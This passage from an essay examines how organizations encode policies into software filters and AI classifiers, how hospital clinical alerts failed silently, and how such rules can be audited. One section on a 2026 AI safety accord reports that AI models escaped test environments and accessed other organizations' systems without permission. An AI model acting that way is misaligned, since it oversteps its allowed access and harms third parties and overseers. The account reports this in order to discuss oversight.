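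*Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) tested whether programmers translate law into software more accurately when they work with someone with legal training. It compared nine teams of only computer scientists with six that paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Each team turned an excerpt from US bankruptcy law into a tool that would tell people which of their debts bankruptcy could cancel. The excerpt covered debts from fraud, family support and student loans. Since a person can have any combination of these, a correct tool has to consider each separately. Only two of the fifteen tools did, one from each kind of team. Several teams of computer scientists believed that the law would forgive a debt from fraud if the debtor enrolled in school.

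In the mixed teams, the law students mostly understood the excerpt, but the code did not reflect their understanding. They wrote outlines or drew flowcharts that did not cover every case, and the programmers followed these documents even when the law students later asked for something different. When one law student pointed out that the tool jumped to the wrong question, the programmer answered that any problem must be in the outline. In half of these teams, the law student took no part in testing. The participants did not recognize the errors in their own tools.

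The study, with one success in nine and one in six, is too small to show that lawyers make no difference, and professionals with more time might do better. But it describes how a privacy manager could help build the filter and still not know what it does. The manager explains the rule, checks a diagram, and leaves the testing to the programmer because testing looks technical.

### When a model reads the policy

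AI systems that read a written policy, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, seem to remove the translation. In Mozilla.ai's documentation for running the model, also titled *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy serves as the model's standing instructions. The model reasons in writing about the text it has to judge, then ends its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

For an older kind of AI filter, people label thousands of messages according to the policy, and a classifier learns to reproduce their labels without receiving the policy itself. If the policy changes, somebody has to label new examples and retrain the classifier. A model that receives the policy each time it is used needs no retraining, so a team can change the rule quickly, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*.

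When a model applies the written policy, the privacy manager can add "a clinic may always have its own data" without asking a programmer, and a new employee can read the same text that the model applies. A capable model should also recognize a list of nine customers, or a list without email addresses, as customer records. But the policy still doesn't specify how many customers make a record. The programmer set that number in a line of code that the manager could have looked up. The model classifies each message separately, and the manager can find out how it applies the policy only by trying examples.

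Different models also give different answers. For its *Technical Report* (2025), OpenAI gave its models several policies at once and counted a response as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard was correct for 46.3% of the texts, the smaller version for 43.6%, an internal OpenAI model for 52.2%, and the general-purpose models from which OpenAI had built gpt-oss-safeguard for about 32%. This measure is demanding, since a model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right only 47% of the time. Newer models may well score higher.

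The differences between models matter more here than their scores. Every model was given the same policies, so a firm that replaced one model with another would change its enforced rule without changing the written one. The two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard had similar scores, but they could have classified mostly the same texts correctly or entirely different ones. Anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard, so a firm that uses it can avoid unplanned changes by keeping an old version. A firm that rents a model from a vendor may have less control over when it changes.

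The model's written reasoning helps a manager see why it reached a verdict, but OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy. The privacy manager might find a correct verdict in a log, justified by a rule the firm never had.

Plain-language enforcement has two further drawbacks. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still judge content more accurately than gpt-oss-safeguard does from the policy alone, so a firm may have to choose between a filter whose rule it can read and one that makes fewer mistakes. Policy-reading models are also slow and expensive to run on everything, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to decide which content its internal version of gpt-oss-safeguard should assess. At the dental-software firm, a message that such a classifier passed over would never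 be checked against the written policy, and the choice of classifier would be one more decision that the privacy manager didn't see.

Some organizations may skip the written policy entirely. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues mention a state agency that claimed its AI system for benefits had "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. If a system learns its rules from past decisions, it may also learn the mistakes in those decisions, and the agency has no text of the learned rules to compare with the law.

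### Exceptions that nobody wrote down

Even a model that interprets a policy perfectly lacks whatever the policy leaves out. Li and Zhao find four gaps between an organization's documents and its practice: unwritten exceptions, missing facts that a decision depends on, the question of who should find those facts, and the failure to learn from mistakes.

Suppose an accountant who works for the dental chain asks for a list of its branch managers. Under manual review, the sales manager would have phoned the chain to ask whether this person worked there. The firm could change its policy to let a clinic's authorized representatives have the clinic's data, but the model cannot tell from an email whether the accountant is one. If it can answer only "VIOLATION" or "SAFE", it has to guess. Li and Zhao propose that a system in this position should record which fact is missing and pass that question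 to a person. An instruction to escalate whenever nobody has confirmed that the recipient works for the clinic gives the reviewer a specific fact to check, while an instruction to "escalate complex cases" leaves the reviewer to work out what is complex.

They also suggest finding exceptions by comparing a case where the rule worked with one where it failed and looking for the single factor that explains the difference. It was right to block the customer list on its way to the freelance analyst but wrong to block the branch list on its way to the accountant. Both files contained customer records and both recipients were outside the firm, but the cases differed in whether the customer had agreed. The policy doesn't mention consent, though consent may be closer to the rule's purpose than the recipient's address is.

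A busy firm is more likely to add the accountant's address to a list of exemptions. This solves the problem for one accountant, but the next clinic's accountant runs into the same block.

Li and Zhao propose their method for others to test, but they foresee that people may not admit where the rule failed, as the method requires, if the organization permanently records their failures under their names. The person who knows most about a missing exception may be a salesperson who got around the filter for a good reason. The county workers in Colorado who entered fictitious data were in a similar position. Each workaround was evidence that a rule was wrong, but writing it down would have meant admitting to false entries.

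### Inspecting code and inspecting people

People do not enforce written rules exactly either, so the comparison so far has been unfair to software. Ars Technica notes that most police officers tolerate 5 to 10 miles per hour above the limit, so the limit they enforce is higher than the posted one. Citron acknowledges that frontline officials make their own policy when the official policy is ambiguous or contradicts itself. Before the filter arrived, the sales manager also enforced a rule that existed only in the manager's head, and it may have been stricter on quiet days than on busy ones. The firm could not have sent the manager ten thousand test messages overnight to find out what that rule was, but it can test a filter this way and repeat the test after every change.

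The Colorado case supports this view more than one might expect. Citron could count the incorrect rules because the system's release notes recorded their correction. Nobody could count the rules that county workers had misremembered or misunderstood when they decided cases by hand. Suppose twenty workers handle 50 applications each, and one of them misreads a rule that affects every application. Fifty people get a wrong decision, and it may look like bad luck. If software contains the same mistake, all 1,000 applicants get a wrong decision, but the pattern is much easier to spot, and a single correction fixes it for everyone. Whether software is worse therefore depends largely on how long the error lasts, and the error that affected Colorado's cancer patients lasted far too long.

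Better design can make code easier to compare with the rule it comes from. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a language that researchers designed for the French tax code. Programs in M++ follow the tax code clause by clause, so a reader can check each piece of code against the passage it implements. The language also lends itself to mathematical proofs that a program meets its formal specification, though people still have to judge whether the specification captures what the law means.

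Supporters of a movement called *rules as code* want to go further. Law Practice Today's *Rules as Code* describes a version in which officials write a law in ordinary language and in code at the same time, on an open and transparent platform. The attraction is that programmers can ask questions while the author can still change the text. If a programmer asks whether nine customers count as a customer record, the privacy manager has to decide, and can put the answer in the policy. Software can also help check the logic of a draft, one of the uses in policy development that Diver examines in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*.

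The speed-limit experiment supports the idea that coding a rule brings out its ambiguities, since the programmers had to decide whether a long stretch of speeding was one offence or many. The bankruptcy study shows that programmers can also miss an ambiguity. The excerpt lets people escape student loans if repayment would cause "undue hardship", a phrase that courts have spent years interpreting. None of the nine teams of computer scientists noticed the ambiguity. Six of them asked users whether they faced undue hardship, and two borrowed a definition from disability law. All six teams with a law student saw the problem, but five of them settled it by making the courts' standards stricter and more definite than they are, partly because clear rules are easier to program. Coding a rule can therefore reveal its ambiguities if someone who knows the rule takes part, but even then that person has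 to avoid resolving them in ways that only make the rule easier to program.

Being able to inspect software also helps only if someone does inspect it and there is enough to examine. According to Citron, Colorado's system kept no record of the facts and legal rules behind each step of a decision. Robohub reports that the legal scholar Harry Surden remarked that tax-preparation software contains many judgements about tax law, which the US tax authority accepts more or less without question. At the dental-software firm, anyone with access could open the filter's settings and find the threshold of ten email addresses, but they could recognise it as a mistake only if they knew that the policy was meant to protect the ninth customer as well.

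## Auditing rules that no one sees firing

One rule in the dental-software firm's filter stops staff from sending clinics' bank details to outside addresses. The privacy manager sees in the log that the rule has not fired for a year. Perhaps nobody has tried to send bank details. Perhaps the firm no longer collects them and the rule is obsolete. A rule higher up the list may deal with those messages first, or a change to the customer database may have broken the rule. The log looks the same in all four cases, but the manager should leave the rule alone in the first, delete it in the second, reorder the list in the third, and in the fourth repair the rule and find out what got through.

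The best-documented examples of this problem come from hospitals, whose electronic records systems contain hundreds of automated alerts, such as a reminder that a patient is due for a blood test. Unlike the filter, these alerts mostly advise. Clinicians see them when they fire but cannot see when one fails to, just as the salesperson cannot see a message that the filter wrongly let through.

### Two alerts that failed quietly

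*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One fault involved an alert for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug that often disturbs the thyroid. The alert recommended a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert, which kept checking for code 40.

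Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so the alert still worked for them. New patients had the new code, but the alert would not have fired in their first year anyway, so the fault had no visible effect for a year. After that, alerts gradually became rarer as old patients came off the drug and new ones started it. The fault came to light in February 2013, more than three years after the code changed, when the alert failed to appear for several test patients while Wright was demonstrating the system. The hospital fixed it the next day. The researchers estimated that the alert should have fired 33,293 times while the fault lasted, but it fired only 23,519 times, so about 29% of the alerts were missing. The number of patients who missed a reminder was smaller than the number of missing alerts, because the alert can fire repeatedly for one patient.

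The discovery prompted the team to chart how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had fired. The chart for an alert that recommended lead tests for two-year-olds immediately looked wrong, because the alert had slowed abruptly in 2009, stopped, and resumed in 2011. Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing of children. The researchers estimated that 176,708 alerts were missing over 850 days, or about 208 a day. The alerts for children aged one, three and four had kept working, which may have made the gap harder to notice.

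The cause was hard to find. Staff were supposed to record every edit by hand in a separate database, but it showed no change to this rule since 2006. An automatic log showed several edits around the right dates, but because of a software fault, nobody could tell their order. The team restored old backup tapes and found that somebody had added two conditions to the rule, one on the patient's sex and one on whether the patient smoked, without specifying which answers should count. The system treated a condition without an answer as false, so the alert could not fire for any child. The researchers suspect that an engineer meant to edit a different rule. If so, the engineer would have tested that rule and had no reason to check this one. Somebody later removed the conditions, again without recording the edit, which fixed the alert before the researchers discovered the problem.

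The firm's filter, which looks for email addresses from the customer database, could fail in much the same way. If the firm moved to a new database and the filter kept reading the old one, the filter would still detect the addresses of long-standing customers but miss those of new ones.

### Too many alerts and too few

Two other faults at the hospital made alerts fire too often. After a software upgrade, the system produced 1.24 million alerts in a few days instead of the expected 381,000. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy contained reminders to order a mammogram and a cervical smear. Many users reported the problem immediately, and the hospital fixed it within days. In the other case, an alert began to recommend aspirin and similar drugs for heart patients who already took them. Users complained almost at once, but the fault lasted 19 days.

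A wrong alert interrupts a doctor, who can see that it is wrong, but a doctor will notice a missing alert only if they remember that the patient needs the test. A doctor who remembers the test has little need for the alert. The people who depend most on an automated rule are therefore the least likely to notice that it has stopped working.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for hospitals' clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and about two-thirds saw them at least once a year. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users' reports, while only nine had found any through ongoing testing and six by reviewing reports on how the alerts performed. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The survey went to a mailing list, and officers who had seen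 malfunctions may have been more likely to answer, so 27 out of 29 is probably too high for hospitals in general. But the officers could count only the malfunctions that somebody had found, and if most of those were found through users' complaints, many silent failures are probably missing from their answers.

The Boston hospital had built its own records system, but most American hospitals buy theirs. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, looked for similar faults in a purchased system at a university hospital in Oregon. One researcher examined charts of 226 alerts over five years and picked out 21 that looked odd. Eight had innocent explanations and four were malfunctions. The team could not explain the other nine, partly because the system overwrote a rule's old version whenever somebody edited it.

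Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions. Three of them had silenced an alert, completely or nearly so:

- Doctors who ordered the blood thinner enoxaparin were supposed to use a form recording who would manage the treatment. The alert that sent them there recognized only a dummy entry in the drug list. When routine maintenance added the real entry, doctors chose that one, and the alert fell from at least 60 firings a month to fewer than 10.
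- Staff switched off a flu vaccination alert after each winter. The analyst who normally switched it back on was on leave at the start of two flu seasons, and nobody else did it.
- An alert reminded a blood cancer clinic to record patients' heights, which doctors need for calculating doses of chemotherapy. It stopped when the hospital discontinued the "department" to which the alert was tied, an entry used mainly for scheduling and billing.

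The fourth malfunction complicates the pattern. An edit that should have made a heart disease alert fire less often at least doubled its firings from about 200 a month, and nobody noticed that either. Users may reliably report an excess only when it is dramatic or absurd.

Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe an alert that silently failed for some patients although nobody had edited its rule. It was meant to fire for smokers who were not taking medicine to help them quit. One such medicine, varenicline, gained approval in 2021 as a nasal spray for dry eyes, and the software automatically added the spray to its list of stop-smoking medicines. The alert then stopped firing for smokers who used the spray, as if they were already getting help to quit. One of the researchers happened to see an advertisement for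 the spray on Facebook and checked the list. In three of the paper's other cases, alerts fired when they should not have, and clinicians pointed out the error in comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!" when dismissing the alerts.

### What a silent month is worth

How much a silent month should worry the privacy manager depends on how often the rule would have fired if it worked. Suppose that, before opening the log, the manager thinks there is a 5% chance that the rule is broken, and that a broken rule never fires. If a working rule fires at random, λ times a month on average, the chance that it stays silent for t months is e^(−λt). By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a silent rule is broken is then

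0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × e^(−λt)).

| Average firings per month if the rule works | Chance it is broken after 1 silent month | After 3 silent months | After 12 silent months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 13% | 51% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 15% |

If a rule normally fires three times a month, then after one silent month there is about a 50% chance that it is broken. If it normally fires about once in ten months, a silent month barely raises that chance, and even a silent year raises it to only 15%. A manager who doesn't know the normal rate can't tell how likely it is that a silent rule is broken.

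The 5% starting chance is an assumption, and the Oregon study suggests it may be somewhat high. Kassakian and colleagues confirmed four malfunctions in 8,300 alert-months (an alert-month is one alert active for one month). If each malfunction lasted two years, a little over 1% of the alerts would be broken at any given time, or nearly 4% if the nine unexplained cases were also malfunctions. With a starting chance of 1%, a rule that should fire three times a month has a 17% chance of being broken after one silent month and 80% after two. Starting from 1% instead of 5% therefore delays the alarm by only about a month.

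The manager can learn a rule's normal firing rate from past counts, provided that the rule once worked. The Boston researchers used the periods when each alert behaved normally to estimate how often it should have fired, allowing for growth over time and quieter weekends. They estimated about 208 firings a day for the lead alert, so a single silent day was practically proof that something was wrong. The hospital had the counts, but nobody was looking at them. Past counts don't help if the programmer mistranslated the rule from the start, because the wrong count then looks normal. Only someone who knows roughly how often salespeople handle customer lists would find three firings a year suspiciously few.

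A manager also cannot tell from silence what kind of problem a rule has. Suppose there is a 5% chance each that the rule is broken, that another rule overrides it, and that it is obsolete, and an 85% chance that it works. If a working rule would fire three times a month on average, then after one silent month the chance of each problem rises to 26% and the chance that the rule works falls to 22%. The manager now knows that the rule probably has a problem, but the three possible problems are still equally likely.

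A rule can also fire less often because people have started to obey it. This is more plausible for the explained block than for silent stripping, since salespeople who never notice the filter cannot learn from it. If the firm has not held any training or changed how it works, a sudden drop in how often an invisible rule fires is therefore more suspicious than the same drop for a visible one.

The manager may know how many messages the filter examined but not how often it should have fired. Suppose it examined 3,000 messages and the rule never fired. If the rule fired on 0.1% of messages, the chance of no firings would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The manager can therefore be 95% confident that the rule fires on less than about one message in 1,000. But this limit applies only to how often the rule fires. Staff may be breaking it far more often, for example if somebody has disconnected the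 filter.

### What audit tools can replace

Auditors have better methods than waiting for a rule to fire. The table shows whether each of five methods would have caught the two Boston faults, and which of the six parts of understanding a rule it can replace.

| Tool | Amiodarone alert | Lead alert | What it can replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit counts | Only after a year, as a slow decline | Within a day | Remembering that the rule exists |
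| Seeded tests | Yes, if the test patient has the new code | Yes | Remembering what the rule requires, once somebody has written the test |
| Replay of old cases | No, if the old cases carry the old code | Yes | Applying the rule and its known exceptions to familiar cases |
| Comparison with human decisions | Yes, if the sample includes patients without an alert | Yes | Nothing, but it can reveal unwritten exceptions |
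| Rule-set analysis | Only if it also checks codes against the drug list | Yes, before the edit takes effect | Working out what the coded conditions and exceptions do together |

A hit count records how often each rule fires, and software can watch these counts for unusual changes. Kassakian and colleagues tested this with control charts, a method from factory quality control. Their charts flagged an alert if, for example, one count was more than three standard deviations from the average or eight counts in a row fell on the same side of it. Only 154 of the 226 alerts had a steady enough history for this. Among those, the charts flagged 18 of the 19 that a researcher had identified by eye as abnormal, plus 44 that he had considered normal. Because the charts were judged against his assessment, any malfunction that they caught and he missed would have counted as a false alarm.

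Control charts are also slow to show that a rare alert has stopped. For random counts, the standard deviation is about the square root of the average, so an alert that fires c times a month on average has a lower limit of c − 3√c, which is above zero only if c is greater than 9. An alert that normally fires three times a month could therefore stop completely without crossing the limit, and the chart would flag it only after eight months with no alerts. By the earlier calculation, such a rule is already about 95% likely to be broken after two months with no alerts.

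An auditor who starts with the rules that fire most often will miss the ones that never fire. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) screened about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, by looking at those that clinicians dismissed most often. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all dismissals. This was a sensible way to reduce interruptions, but clinicians can't dismiss an alert that never fires, so an auditor needs a list of every rule that should be running to find it.

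The same study shows that alert counts can reveal when a problem began without explaining it. One alert, which warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection, began firing much more often in April 2023. The hospital's panel of more than thirty experts was unfamiliar with the alert, and technical staff found no error or recent change in its logic. Interviews with clinical staff pointed to two likely reasons. The hospital had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, and the nurses at one site, many of them new, thought that checking isolation precautions was not their job. The alert had originally gone to infection control staff, and the researchers recommended sending it to them again.

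A seeded test is a known violation planted to see whether the system catches it. The demonstration that exposed the amiodarone fault served as one by accident. At the firm, the privacy manager could invent a clinic and its customers, then try to email the customers' records to an outside mailbox that the firm controls. If the filter removes the file, it is working for that kind of file, even if real violations are rare. Seeded tests can also keep human reviewers alert, since people miss more violations when violations are rare.

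The seed has to enter the system in the same way as a real case. A test patient created before November 2009 would still have had amiodarone's old code, so the alert would have fired and the hospital would have concluded that everything was fine. The firm would get the same false reassurance if it added its invented customers to the old database. The choice of seeds also depends on what the tester knows. A tester who looked at the filter's settings might plant a list of ten customers and see the filter catch it, but one who knew the policy would also try a list of nine. AI systems that read a written policy need many seeds, because they may classify the same violation differently when the wording changes. A system that catches 20 out of 20 varied seeds could still be missing up to 14% of similar violations, at 95% confidence.

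In a replay, the auditor runs old cases through the current rules and looks for results that have changed. This can catch accidental edits like the one to the lead alert, because records of two-year-olds that used to trigger the alert would no longer do so. The hospital had no such routine for checking rules that nobody meant to change. But a replay will show no change if the filter has let through lists of nine customers since its first day. Old cases also don't include anything new, such as a nasal spray approved last year. For the firm, storing thousands of old emails for replays would create another copy of the records that the rule protects.

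The auditor can also ask people to judge a sample of cases without seeing the software's decisions, then examine the disagreements. The sample must include messages that the filter let through, or it cannot reveal what the filter missed. Suppose the filter passed 10,000 messages, of which 20 were violations. A random sample of 500 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. If all 20 are among the 1,000 messages with spreadsheets, a random sample of 100 of those has an 88% chance of containing at least one. But the manager needs to know where violations tend to occur to choose that smaller sample, and would still miss lists pasted into the text of a message. Comparing people's judgments with the filter's can uncover an exception that nobody wrote down, such as a clinic's right to its own data, but only if the reviewers understand the rule well enough to recognize the filter's mistake.

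### Finding conflicts without any cases

Rule-set analysis examines the rules themselves, without waiting for a message. Suppose the filter works down a list and applies the first rule that matches. One rule lets approved partners receive any file, and a later rule removes customer lists sent to the freelance analyst. If somebody adds the analyst to the approved partners, the later rule can never fire. A program can detect this from the two rules alone, which is one of the four explanations for a silent rule. It could also have flagged the lead alert as soon as somebody added a condition that was always false. People find such conflicts hard to spot because a list of 100 rules contains 4,950 pairs, and sometimes several earlier rules together block a later one.

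Network engineers have long used this kind of analysis on firewalls, which allow or block traffic entering or leaving a network by checking it against a list of rules. In 2004, the computer scientist Avishai Wool published a study of 37 corporate firewalls. Many had rules that violated well-established security guidelines, and more complicated rule sets tended to contain more errors. He found the same in a larger study in 2010. Companies can therefore have badly configured rules even when the rules are precise and technical specialists manage them. Wool compared the firewalls with general guidelines, so he could tell that a rule was risky, but not whether the company had a good reason for it.

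Some programs can check an access policy, the rules on who may open which files, against every possible request, whereas a seeded test covers one request at a time. Amazon's Zelkova translates cloud customers' access rules into mathematical logic and searches for any request that would violate a stated requirement, such as that nobody outside the company can read a particular folder. Margrave, an academic tool, can compare two versions of a policy and list the requests they treat differently, which would help a manager see what an edit changed. But somebody has to state the requirement or decide whether the difference is acceptable. These methods also need exact conditions. If an AI model enforces a policy written in ordinary language, another model can look for contradictions in the text, but it cannot prove that there are none.

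Simpler searches can help too. Wright and colleagues noticed in their 2022 study that a list of medicines was often wrong if it contained both a form of a drug that acts on the whole body, such as tablets, and a form of the same drug that acts only locally, such as eye drops. They recommend searching for all such lists, which would have found the problem with the nasal spray without anybody seeing an advertisement. But people had to know what the alerts were for to realize that this combination was suspicious.

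None of the five tools can supply a rule's purpose. For the height alert in the Oregon cancer clinic, a hit count would show that it had stopped firing, and an analysis could show that it referred to a department that no longer existed. Whether to delete the alert or move it depends on why the hospital wanted it, which neither the count nor the code records. Doctors still need patients' heights to calculate chemotherapy doses, so the hospital should have moved the alert if the patients had moved to another department, and deleted it if nobody treated such patients any more.

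The tools also cannot identify who has the authority to change a rule. A log may show who last edited it, but that could be an engineer who meant to edit a different rule. Al Wahsh and colleagues concluded that each alert needs someone who stays responsible for it after it is introduced. Tools can do much of the work of detecting faults, which weakens premise 4 of the argument, that auditing needs either understanding or signals from encounters. But a few people still need to know what the rules are for.

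### Who audits AI companies' controls

AI companies have to audit their own rules, such as controls meant to stop a model from breaking into other computers. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump on how to oversee such rules. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement's four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently, and a committee of independent board members that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

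As of early December 2026, the external audits under this agreement had not begun. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aimed to have the board committees meet by the same date. An auditor hired on time could therefore spend a month without minimum standards to audit against. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

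The companies choose their own auditors, and the agreement creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, Mascellino reports. He also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The Commerce Department already has an AI safety centre that is supposed to be independent. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence.

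The auditors will face the same problem as the privacy manager. If a control reports no attempted break-ins for a month, the models may have behaved well or the control may have missed their attempts. Before the agreement, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without permission. Seeded tests can show whether a control detects a known kind of break-in, but the auditor has to think of which kinds to test. According to The Straits Times, the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. That assessment compares the enforced rule with the intended one, and an auditor could complete it without asking whether the designers intended the right thing.

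## Where the pressure to revise a rule comes from

An audit can show that the dental-software firm's filter enforces the records policy correctly, but not that the policy is right. Suppose more and more clinics hand their bookkeeping to outside accountants, who ask the firm's salespeople for the clinics' records. The policy makes no exception for accountants, so the filter removes the files. The filter still passes every seeded test, but clinics can no longer get their own data to their accountants.

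The privacy manager did not foresee this when writing the policy, so he or she has to learn of it from someone else. A salesperson might complain about the rule, request an exception before sending a file, or appeal a block afterwards. She might also break the rule openly or quietly find a way around it. Which of these can happen depends on how the firm enforces the rule.

| Signal | Manager review | Pop-up | Explained block | Silent stripping |
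|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Yes, to the sales manager | Yes | Yes | Only about a glitch, to technical support |
| Request for an exception | Yes | Seldom, since she can send the file anyway | Yes, if she knows whom to ask | Only if she knows the rule from elsewhere |
| Appeal | Yes, to someone above the manager | Nothing to appeal against | Yes, if the firm offers a way | No |
| Open disobedience | Only if the manager knowingly approves a forbidden file | Yes, by sending the file anyway | Not by email | No |
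| Quiet workaround | Yes, such as private email | Little need for one | Yes, such as a disguised spreadsheet | Only by accident |

The accidental workaround is the oddest of these. A salesperson who thinks the email system is broken may send the accountant a file-sharing link instead. She has broken the rule without objecting to it, but if the privacy manager found the link, he would mistake it for an objection.

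Most mistaken removals also never lead to a complaint. Suppose the filter removes 60 files a year that accountants ought to have. With the explained block, if one salesperson in ten complains to the privacy manager, the manager gets about six complaints a year. With silent stripping, suppose half the accountants mention the missing file, one in fifty of the salespeople they tell suspects a rule, and one in ten of those complains. Each removed file then has a 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.1% chance of producing a complaint, and the manager would wait nearly 17 years on average for the first one. These percentages are invented, but they would have to be very different to close the gap.

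### Mistakes that meet no resistance

Legal scholars use the term *perfect enforcement* for technology that prevents or catches nearly every violation of a law. Mulligan (2008), in *Perfect Enforcement Of Law*, mentions cameras that photograph cars running red lights and web crawlers that look for illegal music files, both of which catch people after the fact. Stanford CIS (2010), a post from the university's Center for Internet and Society, contrasts traffic cameras with speed bumps, which make speeding difficult.

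The legal scholar Zittrain discusses perfect enforcement in a book chapter on devices that their makers can still control after sale, such as video recorders and phones. He argues that regulators sometimes misread a law or translate it badly into technology and, like Tien, thinks that people object to a mistake only if they notice it. He adds that traditional enforcement depends on many helpers, some of whom refuse, delay or leak when they think an action is wrong. Enforcement through technology needs few, so mistakes meet less resistance and can last longer.

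Zittrain's best example compares police searches of every car near the site of a terrorist threat with a case in which the FBI listened to people in a car by remotely switching on its built-in microphone. The police searches inconvenience many drivers, who can object through the courts or at elections if the searches become excessive. The public knows about the FBI's listening only because the manufacturer formally objected.

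Sales managers at the firm used to review messages and could tell the privacy manager when they disliked turning a clinic's accountant away. Now the filter does the reviewing, so nobody hears their objections anymore. This loss is easy to overlook because it affects the people who enforced the rule rather than those who had to follow it.

Zittrain considers the obvious objection to this argument, that people who think a law is bad should campaign to change it rather than rely on its being hard to enforce. He mainly answers that many countries offer no fair way to change the law. A firm isn't a democracy either, but a reasonable privacy manager will listen to a good case for changing a policy, so the objection works well for the explained block. It fails for silent stripping because people can't campaign against a rule they have never noticed.

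Zittrain also defends what the law professor Tim Wu calls "tolerated uses". A media company that finds clips of its programmes on YouTube can leave them there while it decides whether they are piracy or free advertising. A system that blocked every clip in advance would take that decision away from the company it was supposed to protect. The records rule similarly protects the clinics. A clinic may be happy for its accountant to have its records, but the filter removes the file without giving the clinic a choice.

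Zittrain notes that film and television companies at first opposed the video recorder, then earned a great deal from video rental, which they had not anticipated. But this is one success chosen with hindsight. For every violation that turned out to be useful, many others only did harm, and breaking a rule is often an expensive way to find out that it is bad. Suppose sending a clinic's records to an unchecked address has a 1% chance of causing a leak that costs the firm $50,000. Ten such violations would cost $5,000 on average. The firm could learn more from a trial in which ten clinics give written consent and the privacy manager confirms each accountant's address, which might take a day's work.

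A trial is clearly better once the manager has a reason to doubt the rule. But the firm has too many rules to run a trial of each. Complaints and violations are mostly useful for showing the manager which rule to doubt.

Some violations are too harmful to serve even that purpose. Zittrain accepts that few people would tolerate a murder, so murder would be a good candidate for prevention by design if that were possible. He also thinks that completely removing leaked medical records could be ideal. A firm that holds patients' dental records has good reason to make some mistakes impossible. It can still learn about such a rule from complaints and requests for exceptions, as long as people know the rule exists.

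### Disobedience as evidence

Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, argues that the legal system adapts more slowly when technology makes violations impossible. The argument rests on an analogy with evolution, in which a species survives changes in its surroundings because its members vary and the better adapted ones reproduce. Society changes, so a rule that was once fair can become unfair. People who break the rule, and officials who decline to enforce it, supply the variation from which legislators and courts can select. Technology that makes violations impossible removes this variation.

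Blasphemy laws are one of his examples. Many Western countries stopped enforcing them in the 1970s and 1980s, and several later repealed them. Another example is a man caught by a speed camera while driving his wife, who was in labour. A court can cancel his fine and so recognize an exception. If his car had been unable to exceed the limit, no case would have reached the court.

Schneier, in *The Value of Breaking the Law*, passes on a similar argument about larger reforms. Minnesota's sodomy laws effectively made homosexuality illegal until 2001, and the state legalized same-sex marriage in 2013. If the police had caught every offender since the 1850s, the argument goes, few people would have been able to see that the law was wrong. The reform must have had several causes, and Minnesotans could also look at places where the conduct was already legal. The firm can likewise ask how other software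 companies deal with clinics' accountants. But if every company bought the same filter with the same settings, the firm would have less to compare.

The analogy with evolution is imperfect, because mutations are random, while a rule owner can choose which change to try and can stop if it goes badly. Custers grants that most deviations from a rule, like most mutations, do no good. He would let enforcement officers depart from a rule if they explain why, but he wouldn't give citizens a right to break the law, because that would make laws pointless. He suggests that technology could record the officers' departures to keep decisions consistent. For the firm, that would mean letting sales managers release a file if they state a reason. The privacy manager would then get a list of cases in which someone who knew the customer thought the rule was wrong.

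In *Legal inflation and defective laws*, Juarez-Garcia (2026) calls a law defective if people widely break it and officials enforce it inconsistently. Juarez-Garcia argues that what people do is better evidence of what they want than what they say, so a "rule of obsolescence" should mark such laws for repeal.

A rule enforced by a filter could hardly ever fail this test. The filter applies it every time and most attempts to break it fail, so a rule that half the sales staff think is absurd would pass as easily as a good one. One version of the proposal has the opposite problem. It would remove laws that have produced no court cases for a set number of years. If technology made a crime impossible, the law against it would produce no cases and would look obsolete because it was fully enforced.

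The firm could count attempts instead, since the filter's log records them. Under the explained block, repeated attempts by people who have already read the explanation suggest they find the rule unreasonable or urgently need to send the file. Under silent stripping, attempts are much less informative, because most people making them don't know they are doing anything wrong.

### Losing practice in choosing

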